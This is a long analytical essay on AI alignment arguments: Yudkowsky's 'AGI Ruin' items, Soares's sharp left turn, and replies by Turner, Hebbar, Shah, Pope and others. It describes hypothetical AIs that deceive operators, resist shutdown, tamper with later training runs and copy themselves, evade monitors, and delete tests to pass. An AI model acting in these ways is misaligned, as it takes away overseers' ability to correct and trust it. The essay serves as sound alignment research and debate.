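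The hardest situation to test in advance is one in which an AI could kill and replace its programmers and knows that it could. Yudkowsky expected that training against a toy version of this situation would produce only local patches, which would break in a far more capable system (item 14). He also thought capabilities would probably increase quickly, and that many of these problems could then appear at about the same time (item 15).

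The usual objection is that developers don't have to make the whole jump at once. A commenter under the 2022 post proposed gradually raising an AI's autonomy and the stakes, with each system helping to supervise the next. Someone asked in reply what useful thing such systems could do before a less careful company built a dangerous one. The commenter suggested safety research, regulatory bodies and monitoring. Another participant doubted that capabilities would grow smoothly enough. A network can memorize multiplication facts one by one, but once it learns a general method of multiplying, the number of problems it gets right may jump.

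The 2026 review supports the gradual plan. The reviewer argued that techniques for GPT-3 never had to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only had to handle each change in turn, such as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The reviewer also wrote that the fast gains described in item 15 had not arrived, although companies already used AI heavily in AI research.

One reply under the review imagined a series of models in which capability rises steadily but danger does not. The models seem harmless up to GPT-6. The next model is only slightly better and behaves well in tests, but once the company starts using it internally, it tampers with later training runs and copies itself elsewhere. This is a good answer to the claim that small steps are safe because each one is small, but it does not show that such a threshold exists or that developers would miss it. Yudkowsky needs both to be true for these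 items to be as decisive as he thought, while anyone who argues from the success of past steps that the next will succeed has to assume the opposite.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher formerly at Google DeepMind, thinks the division into inner and outer alignment creates much of the difficulty it describes. His *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* describes the strategy behind the division, in which developers write an objective that captures what they want so well that a very capable AI could safely optimize it. They train the AI on that objective, then try to make the AI care only about it. Turner thinks both finding such an objective and instilling it exactly may be harder than alignment itself, and that neither is necessary.

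Turner's main point is that a loss function is a tool for changing how a network computes its outputs. When an agent gets a reward for putting away trash, the update strengthens whatever computations led it to do so. This doesn't require the agent to want reward. He compares the loss to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it treats for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws for their own sake, and would be happy if the dog learned to stand without adopting "lift your paws" as a goal.

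Failing to internalize the loss is therefore not the same as failing to acquire the goal that the developers want. Turner can accept the main claim of item 16 and still deny that it is bad news. He would regard perfect inner alignment with an evaluation procedure as a mistake. An AI that cares about how many diamonds an evaluator expects from its plans, rather than about diamonds themselves, has a reason to look for plans that the evaluator wrongly rates highly. Turner was 95% confident that any such evaluator would have errors that a superintelligent AI could exploit. He compared the strategy to building an AI that cares only about making toasters and then arranging the world so that it can make toasters only by making diamonds, and he argued that it would be better to make the AI care about diamonds.

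Turner also applied this criticism to the list. He agreed with item 18 that reward is not a reliable sign that an action was aligned, but replied that it doesn't have to be. In his view, developers need rewards that produce good changes in the AI, and they should not want an AI that mainly values its own reward. Against item 19, he denied that present methods align an AI with its sense data and reward even in theory. He argued that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about those things either, so there's no special reason to expect an AI's goals to be limited to its sense data.

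This criticism weakens the argument at step 3. If training seldom produces AIs that pursue reward, few of them may cause the disaster in item 18. The criticism also changes what the diamond and strawberry tasks show. Researchers had failed to find a safe objective even for these simple goals, and many took this as evidence that alignment is hard. Turner thought the failures were at least partly evidence against looking for such objectives. The failures would be expected whether or not it was easy to shape an AI's goals by other means.

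Turner may be partly wrong about Yudkowsky. He suspected that Yudkowsky half believed in the genie he was mocking, and he could point to Yudkowsky's remark that alignment would be easier if a loss function exactly captured what people wanted. Turner said that treating a loss as a goal confuses types. But Yudkowsky added in the same remark that alignment still wouldn't be easy, because outer optimization doesn't create good inner alignment. In item 16 he also denies that the loss becomes the AI's goal. Turner agrees, but they disagree about whether it makes sense to start with a loss that expresses the intended goal.

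The best reply to Turner comes from item 17. Even if a loss function is a chisel, developers still have to know which goal a given series of rewards will carve into a network and check the result, and they have no general method for either. The dog trainer has long experience with dogs and can see whether the dog stands up. Developers have less experience of shaping AIs and none of shaping AIs more capable than themselves, and testing an AI's behaviour may not reveal the goal behind it.

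Turner largely concedes this. He agrees that nobody knows how to make superintelligent agents reliably learn values compatible with human ones, and he thinks the main difficulty is that training might instil values the developers didn't want. He is more hopeful about what happens afterwards. If an AI comes to care about bananas early in training, he argues, it has a reason to steer its later training to preserve that value. He called this case reasonably strong but not airtight. Such steering would help developers who had already instilled the right value, but it would equally help an AI keep a wrong one.

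Turner's objection therefore removes one reason to expect failure but doesn't provide a way to succeed. Developers who accept it can stop trying to write a perfect objective and study how different kinds of training shape a network's values, which may be a much easier research problem. But until they solve it, item 17 still holds, and so does the claim that no known method lets them choose an AI's goal, in a form Turner could mostly accept.

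### Do humans make item 19 look easier?

Turner's most hopeful evidence is that people come to care about things in the world. Each person learns under the influence of a reward system in the brain, but most don't end up caring only about its signals. He describes human values as inner alignment failures with respect to that system, which have occurred billions of times. He thinks human learning is a better comparison for AI training than evolution is, because a brain, like a neural network, learns through many small updates. Human learning is also the only process known to have produced human values in a generally intelligent mind, and it did so without the exact inner alignment that the standard strategy calls for.

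A similar disagreement arose in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. One commenter argued that people draw the wrong lesson from mesa-optimization, and that learning about it should make alignment look easier than it did before. The commenter granted that our inability to write human values down as code is discouraging, but said humans show that a learned system can come to point reliably at something complex even when the process that shaped it points only at a few crude things. The reply was that humans do point at some complicated things, but the process that achieves this does not suggest how to make a mesa-optimizer point at particular complicated things specified by someone else.

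Another participant asked whether this meant that minds can care about reality but nobody knows how to make their values form around a particular part of it. The answer was yes. The participant then argued that the problem must be solvable, since the human genome solves it millions of times a day. The person replying said everyone already agreed it was possible in principle, as Yudkowsky had said in the post, and that the important question was whether the human case made the problem look more tractable. They thought it did, at least slightly.

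They also suggested that better evidence would be something in the outside world that humans consistently care about, although no simple sensation goes with it. Sex is a weaker example because it comes with strong physical rewards. This is the right kind of evidence to ask for, because only a goal that recurs across many people would suggest that the process can be aimed. An individual who ends up caring about something in the world shows that item 19 doesn't prevent caring about the world in general.

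If such goals exist, they may be quite encouraging. Turner and Quintin Pope have argued that the genome is limited in much the same way as AI developers are. A person's concepts form through learning, after the genome is fixed, so the genome cannot refer directly to the concept of a friend or a diamond. If it still leads most people to care about their friends, it must do so through fairly crude rewards and a suitable way of learning, and developers have tools of the same general kind. But developers don't yet know which rewards and way of learning would work, and evolution made a great many attempts before finding the human combination.

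Another, more technical answer to item 19 is to build an agent with an accurate internal model of the world and define its values over the state of that model instead of over its sense data. The agent would then place no value on a photograph of a diamond if it knew it was a photograph. This solves the webcam problem, but developers would still have to find out which part of a learned model represents diamonds, a problem Yudkowsky called ontology identification in 2015.

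By 2026 the debate could draw on much more capable AI systems. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* expresses irritation with item 19 and compares it to the claim that language models aren't intelligent because they only predict the next word. It gives the hypothetical example of someone who watches an AI build a vast structure around the sun and still asks whether it was really just optimizing its sensory data. A commenter replied that there is a real difference, because an AI that cared only about some simple function of its sense data would do something like wireheading, which means taking control of the signal itself. If the AI built the structure and left people alive, the commenter argued, that would be good evidence that it cared about more than its sense data.

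Another commenter objected that no publicly known technique gives good reason to believe that training instils preferences about the world instead of about sense data. The reviewer admitted to attacking a strawman and decided to remove the passage. Another participant, who thought future AIs would probably care about the world, said that newer coding models deleted tests to get a passing result less often than earlier ones, which suggests that developers can move an AI's preferences towards real success. But the same participant acknowledged that current models still often seek the appearance of success, and counted this as evidence on the other side. The coding example is also ambiguous, because a model that has learned to avoid one obvious kind of cheating may care no more than before about whether the program works.

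The participants who disagreed about item 19 agreed about item 17. One argued that nobody knows what preferences current models have, or how to reliably steer which ones they acquire. The other accepted this and disputed only whether it is especially hard to make an AI care about the world instead of its senses. If that isn't especially hard, an AI might well come to care about things in the world, but its developers still would not have chosen which things.

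## Why would capabilities generalize further than alignment?

In items 16 to 19 of his list, Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect that a trained AI will pursue a goal its developers did not choose. Such an AI is dangerous if, like the red-seeking maze agent, it stays competent in situations very unlike its training while its good behaviour breaks down. Yudkowsky argues in items 21 to 24 that developers should expect this combination, and Soares makes it the main subject of his essay.

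Yudkowsky and Soares both accept that an AI's good behaviour can carry over to situations fairly similar to those in training. They claim that its competence carries over further, once it can master fields such as physics or bioengineering without specific training in their hardest tasks. They argue that competence has a common core that experience keeps correcting, and that goals have no such core. They add that an AI can keep gaining competence in ways that don't improve its goals, and that greater competence gives it reasons to get around the limits its trainers imposed.

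### Mistakes that experience corrects

An AI with a false belief about the world will sooner or later make a wrong prediction or a plan that fails. In training, its loss then rises and gradient descent changes the network. Yudkowsky says in item 21 that reality "hits back" against false beliefs and faulty ways of forming beliefs. He argues that there is something close to a single set of right answers about what the environment is like, how to learn about it, and which actions would have a given result. Even a simple training process therefore pushes a system towards those answers.

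In item 22 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky explains why a correction in one place should help in others. He thinks complicated minds work because of a relatively simple structure, without which there would be no general intelligence, only many unrelated special-purpose skills. Soares compares this structure to the laws of arithmetic, which cover countless facts about what happens when people pool their apples and divide them up again. Many different training tasks can therefore teach an AI the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning well.

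This also makes it hard to limit an AI's abilities to chosen tasks. In item 8, Yudkowsky gives the example that nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones, because any method that works for red cars works for blue ones. An AI that is good enough at solving the problems people give it will also be good at solving some that they don't want it to solve.

One defender of the argument reasoned that developers who want an AI to understand the world economy don't have to teach it every fact. They can give it sound habits of reasoning and enough knowledge to get started, and it will work out the rest. But the defender argued that they can't get it to value a particular state of the economy this way, because it could understand that state perfectly and still be indifferent to it.

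### The free parameter

A utility function is a rule that ranks outcomes by how much an agent wants them. In the second half of item 21, Yudkowsky argues that the choice of utility function is almost unlimited, and that many are stable, meaning that an agent with one would still endorse it after thinking it over. An AI that wants to make diamonds and an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi could be equally good at forecasting the weather, and neither could learn from weather data that its goal was wrong. Training would not correct a goal that produces bad behaviour only outside the training cases.

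Soares explains this with an "attractor well". In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system tends towards from many different starting points, as a ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom. He thinks good capabilities are like this, which would explain how natural selection arrived at general intelligence without foresight. But in his view the well doesn't determine what the AI optimizes for, and he knows of no similarly strong pull towards the objectives that developers prefer. His "sharp left turn" is the point at which a system slides into the capabilities well.

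The claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment is stronger than the orthogonality thesis, which is compatible with training reliably producing good goals. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the pressure toward capабility is stronger than the pressure toward alignment.

The inequality may continue after training. Another defender of the argument imagined a model that wrongly learns, from an accident in its data, that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with a 2. Later the model uses such an answer in a program that simulates a bridge in a storm, and the program works badly. The model finds the mistake and stops trusting the rule, without a trainer's help. Suppose flawed feedback also taught the model to seem nice and to make people psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice this tendency in itself, but no failed program shows that it is a mistake. Whether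 the model tries to change depends on what it already values.

Not everyone agrees that alignment lacks a simple core. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, an August 2022 post, collected eight team members' views on each item of Yudkowsky's list. Items 21 and 22 were among the most divisive. One member mostly agreed with item 22 but suggested that "help this agent" looked like a fairly simple core for alignment, and another thought there might be a system for which alignment was an attractor.

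Developers need a goal that leads an AI which has most of it to acquire the rest. A core that is simple to state would not be enough, since "make diamonds" is simple to state and lacks this property. The best candidate is a wish to have whatever goal the trainers intended. What they intended is a fact about the world, so an AI with that wish could discover mistakes about its goal as it discovers other mistakes. But developers would first have to instil the wish accurately enough for it to govern everything else the AI does.

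Soares gave much the same answer to someone who suggested that modest goals, such as having little impact and deferring to the operators, might have a wide basin of attraction. An AI doesn't need a subtle grasp of ethics to work out that people object to being killed. Soares agreed that this plausibly made corrigibility a lot easier than giving an AI all of humanity's values, but he denied that it showed how to point an AI at the modest goal or keep it there as its capabilities grew.

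### Thirty-one goals and one skill

An example invented for this report shows how training can perfect a skill without determining the goal. Developers train an agent to reach doors in mazes. Every door is red and rectangular, has a handle and hinges, and leads to another room. No other object in the mazes has any of these five features. Suppose the agent's goal is to reach an object with a particular combination of one or more of these features. There are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 such combinations. In these mazes, every door has all of them and no other object has any, so all 31 possible goals earn the same reward. The developers want only one of these goals, which is to reach an object that leads to another room, whatever its other features.

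All 31 goals also require the same skill. An agent that forgets which corridors it has tried will lose time in every maze, whichever goal it has, so training on any maze helps correct this fault. But a wrong set S doesn't hurt the agent's performance in any of these mazes. More training on them would improve the agent's navigation without giving it any more evidence about which goal the developers intended.

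Now the developers add one maze with a rewarded door that is blue. An agent whose set includes "red" finds nothing there that it wants and loses the reward. This rules out 16 goals and leaves the 15 non-empty sets that can be made from the other four features. Other additions would rule out more goals or fewer:

| One maze added to the original training | Goals ruled out | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
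| A rewarded door that is blue but otherwise normal | 16 | 15 |
| An unrewarded red apple | 1 | 30 |
| An unrewarded dummy door, normal except that it is fixed to a solid wall | 15 | 16 |
| A rewarded round, blue, sliding hatch without a handle | 30 | 1 |

One maze with the hatch is enough to single out the intended goal, because the hatch shares only the intended feature with the other doors. So training can select a goal very efficiently if the developers know which features to separate. In this example they have a complete list of five features, but nobody has such a list for the goals that a large neural network might learn.

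It also doesn't follow that each of the 31 goals has a 1 in 31 chance. Training methods have inductive biases, so an agent may well learn "red" long before it learns anything about where doors lead. A critic of MIRI's later writing argued more generally that if training were as unpredictable as a count of possible goals suggests, it would be hard to explain why current methods of shaping a model's behaviour work at all. The critic cited experiments in which separately trained networks were surprisingly similar. Someone replied that a consistent bias helps only if it favours the intended goal, and that the simplest pattern in a set of data may be one its makers never noticed. This seems right, but it turns the problem into one that researchers can study on small systems, by finding out which goals a given kind of training favours.

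Colours and handles are easy to separate because testing an AI on a blue door is safe. Features are hard to separate when they occur together in every situation that is safe to test. For example, an AI that does what its operators ask behaves identically to one that does so only while they can correct it, until the operators lose that ability. To tell the two apart, a test would have to give the AI a real opportunity to escape control, which is the situation Yudkowsky described in item 14. Developers can stage a false opportunity instead, but the test then works only if the AI mistakes it for a real one.

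An AI that wants good results and one that wants its operators to believe the results are good will behave differently as soon as they can fool the operators. Developers can test for this on a small scale, using tasks where they know the right answer and the graders do not. Other goals may lead to different behavior only when the AI has options that nobody has thought of yet, such as those a new technology would create, and developers cannot design tests for those.

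In the DeepMind survey, one respondent called item 14 "misleadingly true", because researchers can create analogous examples before the first critical try. Another rejected item 10, which holds that alignment must carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones, and asked why developers should rely on this when they could train for what they want under the dangerous conditions. Yudkowsky says developers cannot train under those conditions if the AI could cause a catastrophe there. Creating analogous examples is more promising. It would work if the goal an AI learns from a harmless imitation of the dangerous case is the one it acts on in the real case, and researchers can partly test whether goals generalize this way.

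### Do gradients teach goals as well?

Vivek Hebbar, another alignment researcher, raised the most direct objection to the free parameter in a conversation that Soares summarized, warning that his summary might be poor. Hebbar argued that every time the AI tries something in training, it gets a gradient that depends on how well the result promoted what the developers value. That gradient carries a little information about both how to achieve things and what to achieve. If the developers had exactly the right objective function, they could therefore keep training until the system was both capable and aligned. It is fair to assume a perfect objective here because Soares thinks alignment would fail even with one.

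The maze example partly supports Hebbar. Training on a maze with a blue door improves both the agent's navigation and its goal, but training on the original mazes improves only its navigation. A gradient therefore carries information about the goal only when the training case distinguishes between goals that fit all the earlier cases.

Others have objected to item 21 on similar grounds. One critic imagined that half of the training examples rewarded an AI for doing the right thing. The critic argued that bad conduct would then raise the loss as reliably as a false belief, and that as the AI improved, training would correct its remaining, subtler faults. For instance, an AI that had learned never to lie could then learn the exceptions.

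Yudkowsky replied to a version of this that the corrective feedback comes from the loss function, which does not capture what people want. If people supply the ratings, an AI can raise its score by deceiving them. He makes a related point in item 20 of his list, that human raters make regular, predictable errors. The theory that best predicts their ratings will include those errors, so an AI that learns the ratings perfectly learns a distorted version of what people want. False beliefs about the physical world aren't protected in this way, since convincing people that a bridge is sound doesn't keep it standing.

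This reply doesn't answer Hebbar's objection, which assumes a perfect objective, but another one does. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi might believe that it will calculate more of them by doing what its programmers want for now. It would score as well as an AI with the intended goal, so the gradient would not favour either. This argument returns to item 17 and works only if the AI already understands its training. Before then, the gradients Hebbar describes could shape the AI's goal.

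Another argument for optimism is that a system needs a vast amount of knowledge to be capable, but perhaps only a small pointer to direct that knowledge at a given task. Training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, cost millions of dollars, while training it further to write summaries cost only thousands. The alignment researcher Beren Millidge has even argued that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. The low cost of training GPT-3 to summarize shows that a little training can redirect a great deal of competence, but it is weaker evidence about what would guide the system on tasks very unlike those used to redirect it.

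### Competence from outside training

Soares also thought Hebbar was assuming that all of an AI's cognitive gains come from training, so that each step makes it slightly more capable and slightly better behaved. Soares expected many of the gains to come from elsewhere. Much of what modern humans can do is recorded in their culture and textbooks rather than in their genes. He thought an AI could likewise start to gain abilities quickly through its own efforts, and that nothing in this process would improve its alignment.

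In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (2022), Krakovna, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind made the idea more concrete so that they could assess it. They suggested that an AI might write documents for its own later use, or search for the instructions that make it perform best. Training might also replace a collection of narrower rules with a general method of learning that works much faster. Or developers might give the AI a memory that lets its knowledge grow from one task to the next. Their methods would seem to work until that knowledge made the AI capable of things it could never do within a single task.

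In all these cases the AI improves without gradient descent changing its parameters, so developers who rely on gradient descent to correct its goals could not do so while its abilities were growing.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, gave a fuller account of such learning in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. He divides it into generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building further ideas on those without limit. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, could do this because the rules determine with certainty who has won. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with only pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense. In early 2025 Byrnes thought that publicly available AI models did hardly any selecting and accumulating of this kind, though he expected later ones to.

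Byrnes argues that this method of learning works in any orderly universe, because the AI can keep using experiments and logical consistency to check which ideas are true and which plans work. It has no comparable way to check whether an outcome is good. Each discovery also gives the AI options that it did not have in training, so its learning causes a distribution shift. The AI stays competent after the shift because it can keep learning in the same way.

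Soares thought the same process would defeat some methods of monitoring. One research plan was to train a second system to report what the first one knows, so that developers would learn at once if it began to contemplate deception. Soares objected that if the new abilities had not come from gradient descent, developers might be unable to remove bad behaviour by applying gradients to it. He added that if the AI had invented new concepts along with its new abilities, the second system might not be able to interpret them when developers needed it most. Hubinger had observed that a current system's values are hard to separate from its capabilities and from how it was trained. Soares similarly replied that he saw no reason to think they would stay that closely connected.

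Much of Hebbar's argument holds despite these replies. An AI's goals can keep up with its abilities to the extent that it gets its dangerous abilities from training and the training cases separate the right goal from the wrong ones. Learning outside training is also harmless if the AI already has the right goal, because it makes the AI better at pursuing what its developers wanted. In a sequel, the DeepMind group examined a plan of this kind, in which developers find a model with good goals before the sharp left turn and rely on it to preserve those goals, which it would have reason to do.

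A commenter thought this plan missed the main way things go wrong, in which the system keeps its old goals but they stop producing what people want because they were never quite what people wanted. In the maze example, an agent that wants red things leading to other rooms walks past its first blue door because it has no reason to change its goal. The sequel's reply accepted that this was a significant challenge, but predicted that an AI which really wanted to be helpful would ask people how its goals should apply to something new. That would work if developers had got the wish to help right.

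### Constraints that get in the way

So far the argument implies only that an AI's goals may fail to improve as its abilities do. Yudkowsky and Soares also think greater ability will break some of the alignment that training achieved. Soares illustrates this with his fictional company, OpenMind. Besides teaching its AI to accept removal from games, OpenMind trains it not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, a game about digging and building, so that it will have little unintended impact. The company has also trained it out of a habit of convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely.

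Then the AI takes the sharp left turn. Soares expects the training against wishful thinking to hold, because seeing bad situations coming is useful for almost any purpose. He expects the training about shutdown to fail, after which the AI will want to avoid shutdown and will deceive people if that helps. The company used similar methods for both lessons, but the AI's growing competence supports the first and conflicts with the second.

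The conflict comes from instrumental convergence. In item 23, Yudkowsky calls corrigibility "anti-natural" to reasoning that chooses actions by their consequences, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". An AI with almost any task will find that it is more likely to complete the task if it stays switched on. Yudkowsky adds that many such lines of reasoning may appear only at high levels of intelligence, in which case OpenMind would not have seen them during training.

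In item 24 he applies this to two approaches to alignment, which he thinks fail for different reasons. He thinks people come to doubt that alignment is difficult because they switch between the two. In his view, giving an AI all of humanity's values fails because the dataset, the learning method and the values themselves are all out of reach on a first try. Building a corrigible AI fails because corrigibility conflicts with something at the core of general intelligence. If that core were neutral about shutdown, trainers would only have to train in a preference.

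Yudkowsky compares this to taking a system that has learned arithmetic from many problems and training it to say, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The true answer is 444, which a system that understands addition can also reach by doubling 222 or by adding 221 and 223. After the training, the system might answer 555 when asked the question as the trainers posed it. But when the same sum came up inside an unfamiliar problem, it would probably use its general method and get 444. This would happen more often the better the system was at arithmetic.

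The comparison between accepting shutdown and believing that 222 + 222 = 555 is weaker than it looks in one respect. A system that corrects its mistakes will reject the sum because it is false, but accepting shutdown is not a mistake of this kind. An AI that valued deferring to its operators above everything else could accept shutdown without any inconsistency. The analogy fits an AI that mainly wants something else, such as diamonds, and also has a trained habit of letting people switch it off. That habit is an obstacle in nearly every plan, and skill at planning is largely skill at getting around obstacles. So this part of the argument depends on the earlier claim that developers cannot choose the main goal, and on MIRI's failure to find a formula for an agent that wants to be correctable.

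Item 23 was among the items the DeepMind respondents agreed with most, and item 24 was among those they disagreed with most. One respondent accepted that corrigibility conflicts with choosing actions purely by their consequences, but rejected what they took to be Yudkowsky's view that every capable system tends to choose that way. The group hoped to avoid building systems that reason this way without limit. Its possible methods included giving feedback on how a system works rather than only on its results, keeping it to limited domains, and restricting what it knows about its own situation. Much of the disagreement is about whether systems limited in these ways could still do very difficult work.

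### One structure or many?

Krakovna and colleagues split the sharp left turn into claims that can be accepted or rejected separately. The basic claim is that an AI system's capabilities will generalize to many domains it wasn't trained for. Two optional claims make the danger greater: that capabilities in different domains will generalize at the same time, and that they will do so abruptly. Another claim is that alignment methods that worked before will fail during the transition. The last is that people will be unable to intervene, because they either don't notice in time or notice but can't make enough progress.

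Much of the argument does not depend on a sudden jump. The AI Alignment Forum's short reference entry *Sharp Left Turn* defines the term by the failure of earlier alignment properties to carry over to new domains and does not mention speed. Soares also denied that he was describing an AI that rapidly redesigns itself. He meant intelligence general enough to be dangerous, of the sort that humans have and chimpanzees lack. Speed matters most to the claim about intervention, because developers have a better chance of repairing a failure that develops over several years.

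The DeepMind group did describe ways a jump could happen. An AI might improve steadily at many skills but be unable to use them well until it gained one more. For example, it might come to understand that it is an AI, how its training works and how people use it, and could then make plans with abilities it already had. Critics reply that companies work hard on every economically valuable skill, so they would find and remove most such bottlenecks early. Progress would then be smooth, and developers could test their methods on slightly weaker AIs before relying on them for stronger ones.

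Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, rejected a more basic premise. In a comment on Soares's follow-up post, he took the argument to assume that capabilities have roughly one natural structure, which nearly any AGI would have unless its builders understood intelligence deeply. Under that assumption, a system would start with both its capabilities and its alignment muddled, then at some point switch to clean capabilities while its alignment stayed muddled. Shah considered this unlikely and found it hard to see why Yudkowsky and Soares were so confident of it. He also worried about AI, but he directed his research at the futures he expected.

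Shah conceded that his plans would not help much if the premise were true, unless they succeeded so well that researchers came to understand intelligence itself. But he distinguished it from a weaker premise, that capabilities can have many structures and the default one is deadly. The default he had in mind was a system that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. If that is only a default, oversight during training might lead to a different structure. Shah planned to make oversight as strong as possible, so that it could detect problems in both an AI's results and the reasoning behind them. A network that got good results by ruthless planning would then score worse than one that got them in an acceptable way, so training would select the acceptable one.

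Yudkowsky's warning about detectors applies here, since training against detected bad reasoning also selects for reasoning that the overseers miss. The warning is strongest if ruthless planning is far more effective than everything else, because training would then strongly favor a hidden form of it. If other structures work about as well, an AI can score well in training without hiding its reasoning. The dispute therefore depends on how much competence an AI would lose with a safer structure. Neither side has measured this, and Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence for a single structure is the evolution of humans.

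Shah accepted part of their concern in an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025. He saw some risk that alignment would fail to generalize when AIs first became powerful enough to take over. But he expected to see problems coming, and thought researchers could already work by trial and error on the underlying challenges, including how to oversee systems more capable than people. Soares objected to such work because it would be done on systems that had not yet gone through the sharp left turn, so it helps only if those systems resemble the later ones in the ways that matter.

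## Does human evolution support either account?

Both 2022 texts take their main historical evidence from human evolution, and they draw two arguments from it. The mismatch argument is that a process can select strongly for some quantity and still produce minds that don't want it. Item 16 of Yudkowsky's list and the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization both use human evolution to make this argument. The timing argument, which Yudkowsky makes in item 15 and Soares makes in his essay, is that human behaviour diverged late and quickly from what natural selection favoured, once people had become generally intelligent. It supports the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment.

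### The mismatch argument

Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as a base optimizer whose objective is, roughly, inclusive genetic fitness. Most organisms, such as plants, just follow rules of behaviour that selection has favoured. Human brains also pursue goals, which lets people do things that are new in evolutionary history, such as building computers. But people generally don't care how common their genes are in the population, and some decide not to have children.

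The 2019 paper put little weight on the analogy to human evolution. It called the analogy an existence proof to some extent, but expressed doubt that it would survive close scrutiny. Yudkowsky relied on evolution much more, treating it as the only known case of an outer process producing a general intelligence.

*Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* pointed out that humans may not be mesa-optimizers in the 2019 sense, since most human optimizing is implicit. This barely weakens item 16. However their brains do it, people pursue things other than fitness with great skill, so they are still an example of inner misalignment in the wide sense.

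It is also doubtful that fitness was ever an objective in the way a loss function is. Fitness is relative, so the average across a species cannot rise. Kaj Sotala has argued that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection acts, not its target. On this view, selection produced hunger, pain and sexual desire, and these drives have not failed. People still have all three, although they lead to children less reliably than they once did.

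Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) went further, calling humans an alignment success. Measured by copies of their genes, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. But Cannell was measuring results, while item 16 is about what people want, and a species can spread its genes widely without any of its members trying to. Developers who care only about results might still find this encouraging, though humans achieved most of this success when they had few ways to satisfy their drives without having children. Birth rates in most countries are now below the level that keeps a population steady.

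A more serious weakness is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness. Soares himself says in *A central AI alignment problem* that apes could not have been led to eat or mate by reasoning that it would spread their genes. Selection could not favour animals that wanted fitness for its own sake if none were able to want it. Biologists worked out the concept only in the twentieth century, and selection has had almost no time to act on it since. An AI, by contrast, may understand what its developers intend during training, so training could at least favour wanting what they intend.

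Soares would answer that people now understand fitness and still don't adopt it as their goal. He observes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their enjoyment of good meals with calculations about reproduction. This is good evidence that understanding a goal doesn't make a mind adopt it, but it doesn't show what would have happened if selection had acted for a million years on people who understood fitness from the start.

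### The timing argument

In item 15 of the list on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky describes a human takeoff that lasted about 50,000 years, which is very fast compared with natural selection. Farming arrived about 40,000 years in and did not immediately break the link between human behaviour and fitness. The link broke later, during a short burst of new technology that included contraception. People had also begun to reflect on themselves more and to learn more from their culture, so many of the conditions that had kept their behaviour in line with fitness disappeared at about the same time. Yudkowsky expects an AI's alignment to fail in a similar way, after seeming to hold for a long time.

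Soares adds that good behaviour before the break is poor evidence of good behaviour after it. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do. But he sees no particular reason why chimpanzees would be more likely than squirrels to give up hunger and eat purely for the sake of fitness if both became much more intelligent. So the prospect of AIs that answer moral questions well did not reassure him.

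He also uses the human case as evidence that capabilities can jump. When people tell him that slightly weaker AIs will always be there to keep a stronger one in check, he replies that humans departed sharply from the trend in what animals can do. With machines, they fly faster and higher than any other animal and carry far more cargo. He lists some of the usual answers, including that humans pulled ahead simply by inventing culture and that nothing inside our existing culture could do the same, but he chooses not to argue the point.

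### Pope's explanation of the jump

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, developed the answer about culture into a full argument, which won first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In most animals, he argued, whatever an individual learns is lost when it dies. Only genes pass to the next generation, and selection changes them slightly each time. Brains learn far faster than this. If a brain makes two updates a second, then over a 20-year generation it makes

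2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates,

while the genome gets one. Culture let people pass on some of what they had learned. Even if only 1 part in 10,000 survives each generation, Pope estimated, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Brains could therefore have improved quite smoothly while human knowledge suddenly took off, because an enormous amount of learning had previously gone to waste.

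Pope argued that AI training has no comparable waste. Gradient descent changes the network's own parameters, which retain what it learns. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run rather than spreading it over millions of small learners that they soon delete. They usually train each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computation than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier runs together would use only about 11% as much as the newest one. Reusing all of that work would help, but by far less than a factor of 100,000.

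To repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, developers would have to build an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it roughly a billion times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Pope compared this to using landmines as hubcaps. The cars would explode, but other carmakers could learn almost nothing from that.

This explanation is an objection to the timing argument. If culture alone would have produced the jump, the jump is not evidence that intelligent systems in general tend to make one. The objection does not affect the mismatch argument, because people would still not want fitness no matter how slowly their knowledge grew.

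Pope had a different objection to the mismatch argument. Each person's brain starts learning afresh from the rewards and experiences of that person's own life, and none of those rewards refers to genetic fitness. People often describe humans as a system that evolution trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one, but Pope thought a closer comparison would be two training runs of the same network on different data. Differences in the two networks' behavior would be unsurprising and would not show that either had generalized badly.

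This seems right about evolution, but item 16 can still be true. If the proper comparison is with learning in a single lifetime, Turner's point about the brain's reward system applies, since most people don't make that reward their only goal either. This supports item 16's narrow conclusion better than evolution does, although Turner saw it as a reason for hope.

### Does the explanation cancel the evidence?

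Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that explaining an event doesn't stop it from being evidence. He imagined a different history, in which civilization took millions of years of steady progress to reach its present state and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. He argued that learning of such a history would make anyone more hopeful about AI, so the actual history should make us at least somewhat less hopeful.

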